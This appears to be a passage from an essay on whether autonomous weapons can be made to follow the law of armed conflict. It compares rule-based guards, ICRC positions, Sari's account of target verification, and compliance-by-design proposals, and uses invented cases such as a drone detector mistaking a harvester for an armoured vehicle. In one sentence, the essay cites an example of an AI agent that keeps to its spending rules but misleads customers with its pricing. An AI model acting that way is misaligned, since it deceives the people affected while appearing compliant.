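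The rule "Attack if the score is at least 0.90" agrees with the law if the score is reliable, the harm from a mistake would be small and no further check is possible in time. Suppose that at 06:12, when the detector labels the combine harvester an armoured vehicle, a second drone with a better camera is two minutes away and nothing is urgent. The rule permits an immediate attack even though the law requires checking with the second drone first, which would probably have saved the harvester.

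### Writing the exceptions down

If a list of conditions leaves cases out, the obvious remedy is to add the missing exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a guard that works this way for what they call social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Each rule has a default, "if this condition holds, do that", followed by any number of exceptions that begin with "unless". When several exceptions apply, the last one on the list wins. If $C_0$ is the default's condition, $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the exceptions and $O_0, \dots, O_n$ the matching obligations, then whenever $C_0$ is true the robot must carry out

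$$O_k, \quad \text{where } k = \max\{i : C_i \text{ is true}\}$$

Their example is a humanoid robot that follows nine such rules while helping diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. If the patient has done fewer repetitions than expected, the robot offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks on its screen how the patient is and what they would prefer. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. When all three exceptions apply, the robot calls the nurse.

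The order of the rules shows which one takes priority, so exceptions are clear, and staff can add or remove rules without rewriting the robot's main program. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot and report that it kept the robot to its rules with negligible delay.

The guard can only choose the right obligation for the conditions it receives, which here come from a smartwatch, a camera that counts repetitions by recognising movement, and the patient's own answers. If the camera counts ten repetitions as six, the robot will encourage a patient who has already finished. Unlike the patient, who can report a pain the robot has not noticed, people on the ground cannot tell a drone that it has misread the scene. De Sanctis and colleagues also handle severe physical problems in the robot's main program, not in the nine rules.

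A version for the invented drone could begin "hold fire, unless there is an armoured vehicle in the box, in which case attack, unless there is a civilian within 50 m, in which case hold fire". If the crew is surrendering and no civilian is near, the last exception that applies is the permission to attack, because no exception covers surrender. Making "hold fire" the default doesn't prevent this, because the weapon is useless unless a later line permits attacks, and that line is the one that lacks an exception for surrender.

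### Who has to judge, and when

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". A machine may carry out technical tasks, but deciding whether an object is a military objective requires a person to judge the particular context. Users of an autonomous weapon do not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen, so before activating the weapon they must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period of its use, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee.

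Like the definition of binding, that demand covers every state $w$ that the weapon might meet. The ICRC's proposals would make it more manageable by reducing the number of states. The ICRC wants to limit how long and how widely a weapon operates, and wants armies to use such weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the United Nations talks on these weapons, welcomes the negotiators' draft as a basis for a treaty but objects that it contains no ban on targeting people and no longer restricts targets to objects that are military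 by nature.

By this standard, the detector's mistaken attack on the harvester could also be a violation by the commander. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. A commander who sends the drone out at harvest time would therefore first need to find out how its detector responds to harvesters.

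Sari disagrees about timing and about delegation. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts:

- gathering information about the object
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding how the law classifies the object
- individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps were about.

By the time a Harpy searches for radars, people have already settled the legal classification, but the other three parts are left wholly or partly to the weapon. There is nothing to individuate until the weapon finds something. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty when the weapon is activated. The same applies to proportionality, which in his view arises only once there is a particular target.

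Sari then argues that the ICRC must either accept that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful or give up its claim that people may never delegate these legal assessments. The first conclusion follows if only people may make the assessments and one of them is impossible before launch. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari would prefer to give up the claim about delegation. The protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in his reading does not limit the instruments they may use. A weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the presumption of civilian status, provided a reasonable commander would accept the threshold. But if people can feasibly verify a target with greater confidence than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal.

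Sari is right that nobody can classify an object before it is found, but a commander can sometimes know that every possible target in an area is lawful without seeing each one, for example in a stretch of sea from which all civilian ships have been excluded. The ICRC's demand can be met there, but not strictly on the invented road, where the possible strikes include those caused by the detector's mistakes. An army could answer that the law requires effort, not perfection, and Sari reports that the negotiators rejected an absolute duty to "ensure" correct identification as unrealistic. On that reading, some mistaken attacks are lawful, and the rule about targets still doesn't bind. Whichever reading of the law is right, the machine determines whether the object in front of it is a tank.

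### Judgement written in advance

Supporters of "compliance by design" want developers to build legal limits into the software, where lawyers can examine them before anyone uses the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that run-time monitors, operators who can intervene, and records from simulations and flights help show that a system is predictable enough to pass a US weapons review. One of his examples is Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software, which flew a YFQ-42A for four hours in February 2026 while an operator on the ground gave it high-level commands.

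Mako says that such designs make compliance more feasible but do not settle the underlying problems. Operators may rely too much on the software's advice, reviewers may be unable to inspect a company's secret algorithms, jamming makes testing harder, and frequent updates make it hard to keep the records current. The law also requires more than predictability. A weapon that reliably destroyed every lorry in its area would be predictable but unlawful. Its log could prove that it stayed inside the area, but not that the civilian harm was proportionate.

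In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose turning the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan into legal instruments that a computer can execute. In the mission plan, each programmable clause pairs a paragraph of the order with code. A guard checks each proposal against the clauses, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to a named officer. For designated kinds of attack, the clauses can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. If the system loses contact, dedicated on-board hardware applies the clauses, and the system's authority lapses at the limits set in the plan.

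They compare the officer to an investor who decides in advance at what prices to buy and sell shares, and who is still responsible for a trade that happens overnight. The comparison works well for a share price, which is a number available from the market, and for the edge of a box, but not for "excessive", which no instrument measures.

Blycha and colleagues concede that a clause does not constrain anything its author left out. Their example is an AI agent that keeps to its spending limit and approved partners but misleads customers with its pricing. They propose adding an evaluator that compares each proposed act with a standard written in ordinary language and refers doubtful cases to a person. This should catch some omissions, but compliance with the standard is then an inferred condition, and the best language model in the early-2026 test of legal compliance still failed to satisfy 8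 per cent of the constraints. They also propose refusing targeting data whose origin or integrity cannot be verified. Verification can show that nobody altered an image after the camera took it, but not whether the vehicle in it is a tank or a harvester. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

### A radar, a truck and a person

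Active radars suit advance judgement better than any other target. Officers can decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and list the signals that identify them. The classification is unlikely to change within a few hours, and the Harpy breaks off if the signal stops. But the signal does not show whether civilians are nearby, and attacking a radar that the enemy has parked beside a school may be disproportionate. Officers can deal with this by confining the weapon to an area they know to be empty of civilians. A guard can enforce that boundary, but people have to keep the area empty.

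A lorry is much harder because its status can change before the strike. Suppose that at 05:30 an officer correctly decides that a white lorry is a military objective because it is carrying soldiers to the front. By 06:12 the soldiers have got out, and the owner is using the lorry to drive a family to safety. The drone then attacks it. The officer's decision was correct at 05:30 and the detector identified the right lorry, but the lorry is now a civilian object. The ICRC gives a similar example of a bus that carries military personnel for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike.

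The officer could let the permission expire after ten minutes, which makes this less likely, but the soldiers may still get out after five. A clause that permits an attack only "while carrying soldiers" is closer to the law, but something on board the weapon would have to detect who is in the lorry and tell soldiers from other passengers. Under British doctrine, as Sari describes it, people constantly review target lists because an enemy headquarters can stop being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. A weapon that is out of contact cannot receive the result of that review.

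A person's classification can change within seconds. A soldier who was a lawful target when the drone began its dive may be unconscious before it arrives. A clause can leave the judgement in every such case to an officer, but this requires a working radio link and enough time for the officer to answer. If either is missing, the only clause certain to stay within the law is one that forbids all attacks on people. Even that clause fails if the detector labels a person "armoured vehicle", and it doesn't protect people near or inside a permitted target.
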